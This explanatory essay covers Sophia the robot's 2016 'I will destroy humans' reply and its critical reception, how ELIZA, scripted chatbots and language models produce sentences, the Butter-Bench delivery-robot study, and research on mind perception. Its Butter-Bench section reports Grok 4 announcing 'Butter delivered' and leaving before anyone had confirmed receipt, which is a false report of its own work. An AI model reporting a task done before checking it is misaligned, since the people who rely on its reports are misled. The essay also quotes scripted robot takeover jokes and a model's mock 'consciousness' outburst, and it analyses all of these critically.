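# Robots as friends, and whether humanlike machine speech shows understanding or intent

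## The 2016 Sophia demonstration and the two questions it raises

In March 2016, the American roboticist David Hanson showed a talking robot, Sophia, at South by Southwest, a technology, film and music festival in Austin, Texas. He predicted that robots would become people's friends. He also asked Sophia, as a joke, whether it wanted to destroy humans, and it answered that it would. The demonstration raised two questions that come up repeatedly about machines that converse with people. One is whether a person can be friends with such a machine. The other is whether the machine means anything by what it says, especially when it says what it wants or will do.

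Sophia is a humanoid robot, meaning one with a human-shaped body or face, and a social robot, meaning one built to interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture or touch. Hanson uses "social" more ambitiously, to mean that Sophia's makers designed it to form relationships (UN News, *A robot's 'father' discusses progress in artificial intelligence and reveals a future*, 2017). A robot can be humanoid without being social. *Sophia Robot* (Riccio, 2021), an article by a theatre director who wrote for Hanson's robots and was for a time the company's creative director, gives the example of Boston Dynamics' walking and leaping humanoids, which have limbs but no face or voice. An AI companion is a robot or chatbot (a program that converses in text or speech) that its maker offers for company rather than for a task. Sophia did not quite fit that description in 2016, since Hanson talked mostly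 about jobs for it in health care, therapy, education and customer service.

### The demonstration

*The Holy Grail* (2016), an SXSW programme entry, lists an hour-long panel on the afternoon of Sunday 13 March with Sophia, Hanson, a head of applied research at Microsoft and the founder of a company that makes home-entertainment robots. The wider public met the robot through a video by the business channel CNBC, which other outlets described and quoted. Sophia had a face with patented artificial skin that could form more than 62 expressions, cameras in the eyes, and a transparent skull that showed the wiring. Hanson had based the face on the actress Audrey Hepburn and his wife.

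The Christian Science Monitor's *Robot Sophia could be a glimpse into the future* (2016) gives the longest version of Hanson's prediction. He told the audience that in twenty years, or about 2036, robots like Sophia would walk among people, help them, play with them and teach them, and that artificial intelligence would have advanced so far that "they will truly be our friends". redOrbit's *Sophia the robot is too creepy and humanlike* includes a further sentence in which he seems to anticipate an objection, saying that these friendships would not "dehumanize" anyone, because they would connect people with each other as well as with robots. He wanted Sophia itself to be "as conscious, creative and capable as any human", which seems to go well beyond what a customer service job would require.

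The robot also said it hoped to go to school, make art, start a business and have a home and a family, but could not do these things yet because it was not considered a legal person. It offered to be an "ambassador" who would help people get the most out of new technology. According to Global News' *Meet Sophia, the human-like robot that wants to be your friend* (2016), when Hanson asked whether it would be his friend, it smirked and answered, "That's a very flattering offer", without saying yes or no.

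Near the end, Hanson asked the question that made the robot famous. TheBlaze's *'I Will Destroy Humans'* (2016), published four days after the panel, quotes him as asking, "Do you want to destroy humans? Please say 'no.'" Sophia replied, "OK, I will destroy humans." According to redOrbit, Hanson laughed, cried "No! I take it back", and told the robot not to destroy humans. Global News adds that he turned red.

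The wording of the reply varies between outlets. TheBlaze, redOrbit and Global News all have "OK" followed by "I will destroy humans". Furness's *'I will destroy all humans,' Audrey Hepburn-inspired robot tells its creator* puts "all" in both the question and the answer and leaves out Hanson's plea for a no. Riccio, who refers readers to the CNBC video, has "Okay, yes, I want to destroy humans" in one passage and leaves out the "yes" in another. The version with "I will" and no "all" is probably the safest, because a report from the same week has it and most of the others agree, though their agreement is weaker evidence if they copied from each other. The difference between "I want to" and "I will" matters a little, because the first reports a desire and the second announces an act. Whether a robot's sentence could do either is a separate question.

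Riccio also credits the line to Audrey Brown, one of Sophia's first character writers. He says she wrote similar lines, including one about a "plan to dominate the human race", and that they drew media attention as intended. He rejoined the company only in 2018, so he is describing a period when he was not its creative director. He doesn't say whether anyone in Austin expected that line at that moment from software that could choose among prepared replies, and Hanson's red face is consistent with either surprise or showmanship.

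### Other answers to the same question

A few months later the robot gave the opposite answer. At a Wall Street Journal conference in Hong Kong it said, "No I don't want that anymore, now I like humans", as Inverse's *Sophia the Humanoid Robot Says She Doesn't Want to Kill Humans ... "Anymore"* reported. The article suggests, half in jest, that Sophia had learned that people do not take such jokes lightly. But a new line from a writer would have sounded the same, and Riccio shows that the company's writers did script later answers to this question. For a 2018 summit in Beijing, they had Sophia respond to it with "Oh, that question again!" and a big smile. The Hong Kong answer may have been scripted too.

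In October 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it was granting Sophia citizenship, which according to Riccio had no legal status and only publicity value. The following month a journalist asked the robot some unplanned questions at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. *An interview with the artificially intelligent robot Sophia* (Edwards, 2017) recounts that he asked whether it liked human beings. "I love them," it said. When he asked why, it said it was not sure it understood why yet. He then asked whether it had really once said that it would kill all humans, and it replied that it was full of human wisdom, "with only the purest altruistic intentions".

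Hanson's robots were answering such questions well before Sophia. In 2011 an interviewer for the American broadcaster PBS asked one of them, an android portrait of the science fiction writer Philip K. Dick, whether robots would take over the world, according to Electric Literature's *Philip K. Dick Robot Will "Keep You Warm and Safe in My People Zoo"*. The Daily Dot's *Sci-fi author's robotic clone plans to keep humans in a 'people zoo'* quotes the android as replying, "you're my friend, and I'll remember my friends, and I'll be good to you". It added that even if it evolved into the Terminator, it would keep the interviewer "warm and safe" in its people zoo. (Furness dates this remark to a September shortly before Sophia's debut, perhaps because the old clip had resurfaced.) Riccio prints a similar line from the 2008 script of another Hanson robot, Bina48, which says that it will take over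 the world someday and that people's fear of it is a kind of respect.

The promise of friendship and the remark about keeping people in a zoo came from one program, in one answer. A listener who dismisses the zoo remark as a joke that somebody put into the machine needs some further reason to take "you're my friend" more seriously. The same applies to anyone who dismisses Sophia's threat in Austin but believes its statement in Lisbon that it loves humans.

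### Perceiving a friend, treating something as a friend, being a friend

Hanson's prediction conflates three claims, though one could be true without the others. The weakest is that people will perceive robots as friends, meaning they will feel or judge that the robots are friends. The second is that people will treat robots as friends, for example by confiding in them, giving up an evening to keep them company, or taking their side. The third is that robots will be friends, which depends on what friendship is and what the robots are like, so people's feelings alone may not settle it.

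Hanson presumably meant the third, since he said "truly". Cynthia Breazeal, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more careful forecast in a PBS science programme. She expected that people would in time have relationships with robots in which "they might feel that it is a friendship", though one of a robot-human kind. Her forecast about people's feelings could prove right even if Hanson's is wrong.

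People can see a robot as a friend without treating it as one. The Next Web (2018) mentions a grocery store that switched off its robot and boxed it up because it was bad at dealing with people. One of the employees cried, which suggests that this employee had come to see the robot as more than equipment, though not necessarily as a friend, yet the store still put it away. A clearer hypothetical case is an owner who sincerely thinks of a household robot as a friend but trades it in when a better model comes out.

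Someone can also treat a robot as a possible friend without already seeing it as one. Hanson treated Sophia this way when he asked it to be his friend, but he was giving a demonstration, so we need not assume that he already saw it as a friend.

Being treated as a friend does not make something a friend either. Suppose someone writes every evening to a person they met online, remembers that person's birthdays and lends them money when there is trouble, but the person is a swindler. The victim perceives a friend and behaves as a good friend would, but the swindler is not a friend. The example involves no machine, so it leaves open whether a robot is in the swindler's position or in one that has no good human comparison.

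These claims also require different evidence. Researchers can ask people how they see a robot and watch what they do with it, for instance whether they hesitate to switch it off. Neither method will show that the robot is a friend unless friendship depends only on the human side of the relationship, which is a philosophical claim that needs an argument.

### Producing a sentence, understanding it, intending what it says

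The reply in Austin needs a similar distinction. Sophia certainly produced the sentence "I will destroy humans". Understanding it would also require a grasp of what the words mean, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what such a grasp consists of. Intending what the sentence says would further require a commitment to destroying humans that guided what the robot planned and did afterwards.

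A singer can learn an aria by sound in a language she does not speak, and deliver every word correctly without understanding it. Some moments in Sophia's Lisbon interview look similar. When Edwards asked, "How do you learn things?", the robot replied with a question about the Bitcoin bubble. When he asked how it knew when to ask him a question, it said "Alright". Both replies are fine as English, but neither answers his question.

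These examples call for a little caution, however. Riccio explains that the robot often misheard and that a garbled sound pattern could trigger an irrelevant reply, so its hearing may have caused some of the trouble. Edwards suspected that one of the robot's conversational strategies was to steer towards topics it could handle, and he remarked that humans do the same. The singer is a clearer example because there is no doubt that she heard perfectly well.

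A person can understand words without intending to do what they say. In 2017 Sophia appeared at a conference in Ukraine with Arnold Schwarzenegger, in a conversation that Hanson's writers had scripted. Schwarzenegger became famous for playing a killer robot in the *Terminator* films. He understood his lines but had no intention of killing anyone. If Riccio is right about who wrote Sophia's threat, its author also knew what "destroy humans" means, but she wanted publicity.

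An opinion piece in The Next Web makes this point with a sock puppet. Its writer imagines walking into an office with a puppet that announces it is a citizen of Saudi Arabia and that all humans must be destroyed. Nobody would worry that the puppet intended harm, because any understanding or intention behind the words belongs to the person whose hand is in the sock. The comparison suits lines that a writer prepared for Sophia better than sentences that a program composed and no person had written or read beforehand. One has to look at the program to judge whether those sentences show understanding or intent.

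Having a goal requires less than having an intention. A goal is an outcome that organises a system's behaviour, so that the system keeps working towards it when circumstances change. In this thin sense, even a thermostat has a goal, though it never states it. If someone opens a window in winter, the heating comes on to bring the room back to the set temperature. A loudspeaker that plays "I want this room to be warm" every ten minutes has no such goal, because it plays the same words however cold the room gets. Stating a goal is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for having one. Finding out whether Sophia had the goal of destroying humans would require examining its behaviour after the demonstration moved on, particularly whether anything it did served that end when someone or something stood in the way.

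The question about speech bears on part of the question about friendship. If a friend must wish one well, then "I love them" is evidence of friendship only if something in the machine corresponds to the words. A sentence that a writer composed to please an audience would be no evidence. But people can form a view of a robot and decide how to treat it without knowing whether it means what it says, and the employee at the grocery store cried without knowing.

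## How a robot comes to say a sentence

A talking robot such as Sophia produces its replies in stages. A microphone records someone's voice, and a speech recogniser turns the recording into text. Another program chooses a text reply. A speech synthesiser then turns the reply into sound while motors move the robot's lips and face. These stages usually run as separate programs, sometimes from different companies, so one can ask at which stage a sentence could acquire meaning.

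### From the microphone to the face

Riccio quotes Audrey Brown, whom he credits with writing Sophia's threat, describing this route. The robot sent its audio over the internet to Google's servers, which returned a string of lower-case words without punctuation. The string went into the chat script, a dialogue program that held the robot's lines and gestures. Recognition worked best for American English, and Brown said even British people sometimes faked American accents to get better replies. Sentences with three or four clauses did not work at all.

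Other software controlled the face. By 2019 Hanson's robots could recognise about thirty people, and when one of them came into view the robot widened its eyes, tilted its head and greeted the person by name. More than thirty small motors, many connected to the inside of the face, made Sophia look human as it talked. If a reply was slow, the software ran stock movements of the head, face and hands to make the robot look thoughtful. A furrowed brow at such a moment showed only that the software had not found a reply yet.

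Of the steps that produce a robot's sentence, only the choice of reply could give it meaning. If an engineer replaced the microphone and speech recogniser with a keyboard, and the voice and face with a printer, the robot would be much less charming, but it would give the same answer to the same question. Mishearing can change the answer, as it can for a person, but only because the program that chooses the answer receives different words. If Sophia meant anything by "I will destroy humans", it must be because of how the software chose that sentence.

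Sophia smirked when it told Hanson that his offer of friendship was flattering, and the smirk changed how the line came across. Riccio explains that writers for Hanson's robots tagged the dialogue with facial expressions, so a smirk like that comes with the line. Some newer voice systems blur the stages, because a single model takes in sound and puts out sound. The choice of words is still as important, but it is harder to find because it happens somewhere inside that model.

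### Pattern rules: ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the first chatbot, ELIZA, between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum. The user typed at a typewriter connected to the computer, and the program typed back. Its replies came from a script, a table of keywords and rules that anyone could rewrite without changing the program. The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The largest script Weizenbaum had tried contained only about fifty keywords.

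*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains the method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program scans the sentence from left to right, finds the keyword "you", and tries the patterns listed under that keyword until one fits. Here the matching pattern is (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words. It splits the sentence into four pieces: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second formula, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), is the template for the reply. The program replaces the 3 with the third piece and prints "What makes you think I hate you".

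This procedure does not depend on what "hate" means. If the user had typed "It seems that you photocopy me", the same rule would have produced "What makes you think I photocopy you". Weizenbaum compares the program to a foreigner who catches only a few words of a sentence, wants to seem interested, and repeats the rest as a question.

A few refinements made the replies less mechanical. Some keywords outrank others, so when a user types "I know everybody laughed at me", the program responds to "everybody" and asks whom in particular the user is thinking of. Each pattern also has several replies, which the program uses in order before repeating any. When the user's sentence contains no keyword, the program can go back to something the user typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman says near the start that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types "Bullies", and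 ELIZA replies with what looks like a therapist's hunch, asking whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. The program had stored her earlier sentence because it contained the word "my", attached a stock opening to it, and printed it when it had no rule for "Bullies".

Weizenbaum reports that some users "have been very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, though he doesn't say how many. According to Richard Wallace, who later built a chatbot, Weizenbaum's secretary was outraged to learn that he could read the logs of everyone's conversations. This account, quoted on a Seton Hill University page, is second-hand, but if it is accurate, she was treating the exchanges as private even though her employer had written the program.

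Weizenbaum's explanation was that users themselves supplied much of the understanding they saw in ELIZA. He chose psychotherapy because a therapist may act as though he knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users likewise credited it with background knowledge and reasoning that it did not have. Weizenbaum acknowledged that concealing its lack of understanding had been one of his main objectives.

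### Sophia's scripts, chatbot and OpenCog

Fifty years later, Sophia's software was more elaborate but still relied heavily on lines that people had written. Ben Goertzel, then chief scientist at Hanson Robotics, distinguished three modes in an account that Riccio quotes. For speeches, and for some interviews with questions agreed in advance, Sophia played back a script. In looser conversation it ran as a chatbot that chose from many templates according to context, and occasionally took a reply from the internet or generated one partly at random. The third mode used OpenCog, a system its designers hoped would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machine intelligence about as broad as a human's. Goertzel described OpenCog as still mostly in research and development.

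Riccio reports that at first the company scripted 90% of Sophia's events. He wrote a commencement speech for the Rhode Island School of Design in which Sophia tells the school's president that going to school would be a delight and asks when it can start. He rehearsed the scene with the president. Sophia had earlier said in Austin that it hoped to go to school. That remark may have been unscripted, but the later speech shows how easily a writer could supply such a wish.

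On its website, Hanson Robotics gives OpenCog a larger role than Goertzel does. The company says OpenCog drives Sophia's conversations, which it says are autonomous most of the time. For prepared speeches, it says the robot uses a mixture of scripted dialogue and technician-moderated AI. The two accounts may describe different years. If they describe the same period, Goertzel's is probably more reliable, because he had good reason to promote OpenCog and still gave it the smaller role.

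According to Quartz, in chatbot mode one algorithm transcribed what the person said and another matched the text to one or more pre-written replies. Recognising a face could also bring up prepared phrases. This method can produce good conversation in short stretches. In a 2017 interview in Lisbon, the journalist asked whether Sophia had seen *Blade Runner*, and it asked whether he meant the book by Philip K. Dick or the film (World Economic Forum, 2017). He felt it was trying to outdo him as a science fiction fan. But in the same interview, Sophia answered "How do you learn things?" with a question about Bitcoin. Goertzel, who was looking after the robot that day, agreed that it did not seem to know how it learned things.

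According to Quartz, experts who reviewed the part of Sophia's code that the company had published agreed that the best description was a chatbot with a face. Quartz adds that this does not necessarily make the software trivial. National Geographic quoted a similar remark by Goertzel from another interview, that none of it was AGI but its combination of perception, action and dialogue was at the cutting edge. The experts' description fits Goertzel's own account of the chatbot mode, so there was less disagreement about how Sophia worked than the public quarrel suggests.

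The quarrel began in January 2018, when Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, responded on Twitter to a Business Insider interview with the robot Sophia. Ghosh reports in *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'* that LeCun compared Sophia to conjuring presented as real magic, suggested the names "Potemkin AI" and "Wizard-of-Oz AI", and accused the outlet of complicity in a scam. In a later Facebook post quoted by The Daily Dot, he called Sophia a puppet with "no feeling, no opinions, and zero understanding of what it says". He objected that many people were being misled into thinking it was intelligent.

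Goertzel replied that he had never claimed Sophia was close to human-level intelligence. He said Facebook and Google did not have such intelligence either, so it was outrageous for LeCun to treat Facebook's systems, which were built for limited tasks, as real AI and Sophia's as fake. He attributed the criticism to jealousy. He also told Ghosh that most people did not care and wanted to treat Sophia as a character even after being told that it understood nothing.

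Goertzel had a point about narrow AI, but it did not answer the charge that the public was being misled. Ghosh notes that Hanson had called Sophia "basically alive", and a listener who believed him would have badly misjudged the robot's sentences as evidence. LeCun's word "puppet" is slightly inaccurate, because a puppeteer supplies each line during the show, whereas Sophia's writers wrote many lines beforehand and software chose among them. A writer could therefore know what every line meant without knowing which one the robot would say next.

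### Large language models

When a robot uses a large language model, usually no person has written its reply in advance. The model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every word or fragment of a word that might come next. If the text so far is "She put the butter back in the", a good model will give "fridge" a high probability and "trombone" a very low one.

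Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text from books, websites and other sources. At each point the model predicts the next word, and the training program calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. To write, the model picks a likely next word, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats.

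A model fresh from this training continues text and does not necessarily answer questions. If someone types "Do you want to destroy humans?", it might continue with an answer, four more interview questions, or a stage direction. So developers train it further on many examples of a helpful assistant replying to people, adjusting the parameters to make such replies more probable. Human raters or other models then compare alternative replies, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The result is a recognisable character with its own manner and habits about what to decline. Some researchers describe the model's speech as role play for this reason. Developers can adjust the character again with written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

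A September 2020 essay in *The Guardian* shows how people could steer a language model before this second stage of training became common. The newspaper published it under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" and credited it to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The essay included the sentence "I have no desire to wipe out humans". But people had asked GPT-3 to write about why humans have nothing to fear from AI and had given it an opening in which an AI promised not to destroy humans, so the sentence continued a theme they had set.

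Editors also shaped the result afterwards, combining what they considered the best parts of eight GPT-3 essays, cutting lines and reordering some passages. The finished article still included the statement that its supposed author would not be able to avoid destroying humankind, because humans would program it to pursue misguided goals. A reader looking for GPT-3's wishes could find both a promise of peace and a prediction of catastrophe in the same article. Both are familiar statements from AIs in fiction and journalism, so a model that had learned to continue human writing could be expected to produce either.

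### A language model that plans and another that moves

Robot makers have since put language models into robots. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrangement that Google DeepMind and the robot company Figure use. A language model plans what the robot should do and handles social behaviour. A second model, called a vision-language-action model, then takes in camera images and instructions and sets the robot's joint angles and gripper position. If someone asks for a cup, the language model might choose "pick up the blue cup" and the second model would work out how to move the arm.

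Sharrock and colleagues at the company Andon Labs wanted to test the planner by itself, so they used a robot without arms, which needed no second model. The small wheeled robot had a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. A language model received pictures and a map, and chose among simple commands such as drive, turn, take a photograph, wait or send a message. The overall job was to pass someone the butter in an office. The researchers ran each model five times on the whole job and on five smaller tasks. Three people attempted the same tasks through a web interface, using the same commands and without knowing the layout in advance.

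The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its attempts on average, compared with 95% for the people. The gap varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Best score by any model | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms the pick-up | 20% | 67% |
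| Plan a long route in short stretches | 60% | 100% |
| Pass the butter, start to finish | 40% | 100% |

With five runs per task, a single success moves a score by twenty points, so the order of the models is uncertain. The difference between models and people is too large to be explained by the small number of runs. The researchers attributed the 60% for route planning to luck, because the successful robot had drifted around a corner after repeated failures. The models tested were those of October 2025, and developers have released stronger ones since.

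In one failed delivery, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sent the message "Butter delivered at your location!" and six seconds later had the robot return to its dock, though nobody had yet confirmed taking the butter. The message was fluent and suited the occasion, but the model had not checked whether the delivery was complete.

The most theatrical sentences came from an early, unscored trial. The robot's battery was running down and its charging dock had malfunctioned, but the system kept repeating the instruction to dock. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 at first reported the failed attempts soberly and suggested that a person check the dock. After about twenty rounds, it was producing pages of mock error messages. Its output included an "existential crisis", a statement that the system had "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos", a line from the murderous computer in the film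 *2001*, and a diagnosis of docking anxiety, followed by a musical about the failure to dock, set to a tune from *Cats*.

Sharrock and colleagues were concerned at first, but they could not reproduce the outburst in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt. The outburst probably happened because people have written many jokes and stories about malfunctioning robots, and because each odd passage made an even odder one more likely. The battery really was low and the dock really had failed, so parts of the text matched the robot's situation. The declaration of consciousness is much weaker evidence, because a parody of a robot in crisis would include one whether or not it was true.

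Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, drew on fiction even more plainly. When the researchers told it to "pass the butter", it once answered with lines from a scene in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* in which a small robot learns with horror that its only purpose is to pass butter. The model added that it was not that robot and offered to help with other things, but it did not pass the butter.

### An illustration: one question in three systems

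Hanson's question, "Do you want to destroy humans?", can illustrate how differently these systems arrive at an answer. Nobody ran this as an experiment. The ELIZA replies follow from the rules in Weizenbaum's published script, and the other answers are reconstructions based on how the systems work.

A user who typed Hanson's question, "Do you want to destroy humans", into ELIZA would have to leave out the question mark, which on Weizenbaum's computer deleted the line. If the user added a full stop and Hanson's plea to say no, the program would discard the plea, because it ignores whatever follows a full stop once it has found a keyword. It finds "you", changes it to "I", and gets "do I want to destroy humans". Only the most general pattern under that keyword fits, the one that accepts any sentence containing "I". The pattern's first reply is "We were discussing you - not me". If the user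 asks again, the program uses the next formula, "Oh, I" followed by the rest of the sentence, and prints "Oh, I want to destroy humans".

For that threat, Weizenbaum wrote only "Oh, I" and a slot, which the program filled with the user's words about wanting to destroy humans. The answer depends only on the script, what the user typed and how many times the pattern has already matched.

Sophia's answer depends on which lines its writers have prepared and how the software matches the question to them. The speech recogniser might return "do you want to destroy humans please say no", and a rule that matched only "destroy humans" would miss the request at the end. Sophia could then reply with a threat, a denial or "Oh, that question again!", depending on which line a writer had attached to the rule. A template like ELIZA's could also turn the question into "I will destroy humans", but Riccio attributes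 that line to Brown, which suggests that she wrote it in full.

A language model with assistant training would very probably say no, and might add that it wants to be helpful. The wording depends on its parameters, the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and a little chance. If the instructions cast it as the villain of a play, the same model might well say yes. In a robot, the model could also choose what the machine does next, whereas ELIZA chose no physical actions and Sophia's chat script selected only gestures. The same model would then produce both the answer and the later actions, but these could still conflict, as when Grok 4 reported a delivery and drove away before anyone had confirmed taking the butter.

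## Why people perceive a mind in a talking machine

Psychologists have studied when and why people credit a machine with understanding, as ELIZA's users did. They use the term "mind perception" for an observer's judgement that something can think, plan or feel. The judgement can be wrong, and two people can judge the same robot differently, so this research can't settle whether any robot has a mind. It is relevant to the weakest version of Hanson's prediction, that people will perceive robots as friends.

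### Social habits

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University argued that people treat computers socially out of habit, an approach known as "computers are social actors". A sentence on a screen resembles something a person would write, so the user applies a rule learned among people without considering whether it suits a machine. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) calls this behaviour mindless and reviews experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers and were polite to them. People also thought that a "specialist" television set provided better content than a "generalist" one, which is hard to explain by a belief that the set has a mind.

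In Nass and Moon's account, a user can behave socially towards a computer and sincerely deny that it has feelings. They therefore reject anthropomorphism (attributing human mental states or character to something nonhuman) as an explanation of their results.

In a 1995 experiment, the Stanford group gave computers personalities by changing only their style. The dominant computer used strong, confident language and went first. The submissive one phrased the same information as questions and suggestions, expressed little confidence and always went second. The researchers had written every response beforehand. Users rated the first computer as more dominant and the second as more submissive, and differences that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand repetitions. But people might also call a letter pushy, so these ratings alone don't show that users perceived a mind in the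 computer.

Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) found in *Are People Polite to Computers?* that participants rated a computer more favourably when that computer asked the questions than when a different computer did. Similarly, people usually speak more kindly of a meal to the waiter than to a friend who asks the next day.

Later evidence suggests that the habit is weaker or less general than Nass supposed. In 2020 Leichtmann and Nitsch adapted the politeness study to robots, and their data did not support the prediction. Heyselaar (2023) goes further in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. According to a preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, adults aged 18 to 29 no longer respond to computers in this way, though those aged 43 to 51 still do. Perhaps people who grew up with computers have learned separate habits for them. If so, results from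 the 1990s may be little help in predicting how young adults will respond to a familiar chatbot, though humanoid robots are still new to most of them.

### Knowledge of people, prediction and company

In 2007 Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed a theory of when people anthropomorphise. In their account, people use what they know about human beings to reason about unfamiliar things, because they know far more about humans than about anything else. They are more likely to do this when the object has humanlike features. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an article from Epley's university, gives eyes and a voice as examples, and *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* adds gestures for robots.

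The other two causes are motives. People want to predict and control what happens around them, and attributing goals to a machine can help when they don't understand how it works. They also want company, so people who lack it should be more likely to perceive a humanlike character in a machine. All three causes could have affected the audience in Austin. Sophia had a face and a voice, most of the audience did not know how it chose its answers, and some of them may have been lonely.

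Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested whether the need to predict how things behave leads people to anthropomorphise them. They gave people descriptions of gadgets that worked either predictably or unpredictably, and people anthropomorphised the unpredictable ones significantly more. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, which recounts the study, adds that anthropomorphising things can also make them seem more predictable. *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* derives the prediction that people should anthropomorphise a robot more when it moves out of time with them than when it moves in step.

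This theory and Nass's differ on whether learning how a machine works should change how people respond to it. If people attribute goals to a machine because they can't otherwise predict it, learning how it works should weaken the tendency. If they are following a social habit, as Nass's theory holds, they might stay polite even to a program they wrote themselves.

### Nicobo's baby talk

A robot may not need to speak well to seem to have a mind. Panasonic's Nicobo is a round, knitted robot with eyes, a nose and a short tail. The Nippon.com article *The Nicobo Robot Companion* reports that it speaks only simple Japanese, something like baby talk. It responds or not according to its "mood", talks in its sleep and can break wind. Panasonic has sold more than 10,000 of them since 2023, at ¥65,000 each plus a monthly fee.

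A Professor Okada, who advocates "weak robots" that need help from people, came up with the baby talk. His earlier robot, the Sociable Trash Box, finds litter but can't pick it up, and waits restlessly until somebody does. Okada reasoned that owners would expect a robot with perfect Japanese to understand them and hold a conversation. If it babbles, they wonder what it is trying to say or wants them to do. He compares this to an owner working out whether a barking dog wants food, a walk or attention.

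Babble also makes a robot's failures to understand harder to notice. Nicobo's answers can't miss the point as plainly as Sophia's question about Bitcoin did, because the owner decides what the point was. ELIZA's role as a therapist made its failures harder to notice in a similar way.

Masuda Yōichirō, who leads the project, says that Panasonic had to give up the precise, repeatable movement it was good at, because a device that reacts the same way each time would not seem lifelike. This fits the gadget experiment. But Nicobo also resembles an infant or a pet, and some owners want company. One woman in her fifties whose children had left home told Nippon.com that it calls her "Mama" and is like a third child. So the robot's appeal doesn't show which of Epley's causes matters most. The owners in the article had also travelled at their own expense to a fan meeting, so they are not typical buyers.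 Panasonic could test Okada's idea properly by giving some owners a Nicobo that speaks fluently but is otherwise identical. Masuda plans to add a large language model, but only to help Nicobo stir its owner's imagination, and he wants it to remain a "two-year-old child".

### Thinking and feeling

People may attribute some mental capacities to a robot and not others. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner argued in 2007 that people judge minds along two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency is the capacity to do things such as plan, remember and control oneself. Experience is the capacity to feel things such as hunger, pain, fear and joy. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) summarises their results: a typical human ranked high on both dimensions, a dog high on experience and low on agency, and a robot moderate on agency and low on experience.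 The difference has moral consequences, because people tend to hold agents responsible for what they do and to think that things with experience can be harmed. Other psychologists prefer three dimensions. Bertram Malle, for example, splits agency into basic abilities such as perception and higher ones such as moral reasoning.

Earlier research found that people considered machines with experience (the capacity to feel) eerier and less acceptable than machines with agency (the capacity to think and act). Chicago Booth's examples of eyes and a voice therefore have a drawback for designers if they suggest feeling as well as thought. The pattern may differ for robots that detect people's mental states. *Mind Reading Machines* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2024) reports two experiments, with 335 and 536 participants, in which people read short descriptions of such robots and found those that detect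 thoughts eerier than those that detect emotions.

In *It feels, therefore it is*, Koban and Banks (2023) examined which perceived mental capacities are associated with saying outright that a robot has a mind. They combined six studies of a humanoid robot called Ray, with 967 participants in total. A hidden operator controlled Ray using prepared responses. Participants rated Ray's mental capacities from 1 to 7 and answered yes or no to whether it had a mind. Overall, 53% said yes, with individual studies ranging from 38% to 70%.

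Perceived feeling predicted that answer best. Each extra point on the feeling scale multiplied the odds of a yes by 1.76, enough to raise a 50% chance to 64%. The multiplier was 1.40 for basic abilities such as perceiving and moving, and 1.08 for social and moral reasoning, though the 1.08 result could easily be due to chance. However, participants gave both their ratings and their yes-or-no answers after the encounter, so some may have decided that Ray had a mind and then adjusted their ratings to match.

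The average ratings only partly support the paper's title. In the study where 70% said that Ray had a mind, the mean rating for feeling was only 2.68, well below the midpoint of 4. Many of these people apparently thought that a robot could have a mind without feeling much, or used "mind" loosely to mean whatever let it answer questions.

### Mental and mechanical explanations

Researchers can ask people to explain what a robot is doing instead of asking them about minds. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, use Daniel Dennett's term "intentional stance", which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. They made 34 short photo stories about iCub, a humanoid robot. Under each story was a slider between two sentences explaining iCub's behaviour, one in mechanical terms, such as calibration,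 and the other in mental terms, such as curiosity. The 106 participants, all native Italian speakers, moved the slider towards the explanation they found more plausible.

Participants explained the behaviour of the robot iCub on a scale from 0 (entirely mechanical) to 100 (entirely mental), and the average was 40.73. The researchers emphasise that this was significantly above 0, but that shows little, because no answer could fall below 0. Averages for individual stories ranged from 10.07 to 78.16, although the robot and its facial expression stayed the same. Answers also tended towards the ends of the scale. Among the 89 participants with no experience of robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 above it. People seem to have switched between mechanical and mental explanations as the scene changed, so the overall average doesn't mean that the typical participant saw iCub as somewhat less than half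 minded.

The presence of another person may have been one reason for switching. The published scores average about 50 for the thirteen stories that included a person and about 35 for the other twenty-one. Marchesi and colleagues report no difference between social and solitary stories, but their analysis tested whether answers to similar stories varied together, not whether one kind scored higher. The stories also differed in other ways, so the comparison of averages is only suggestive.

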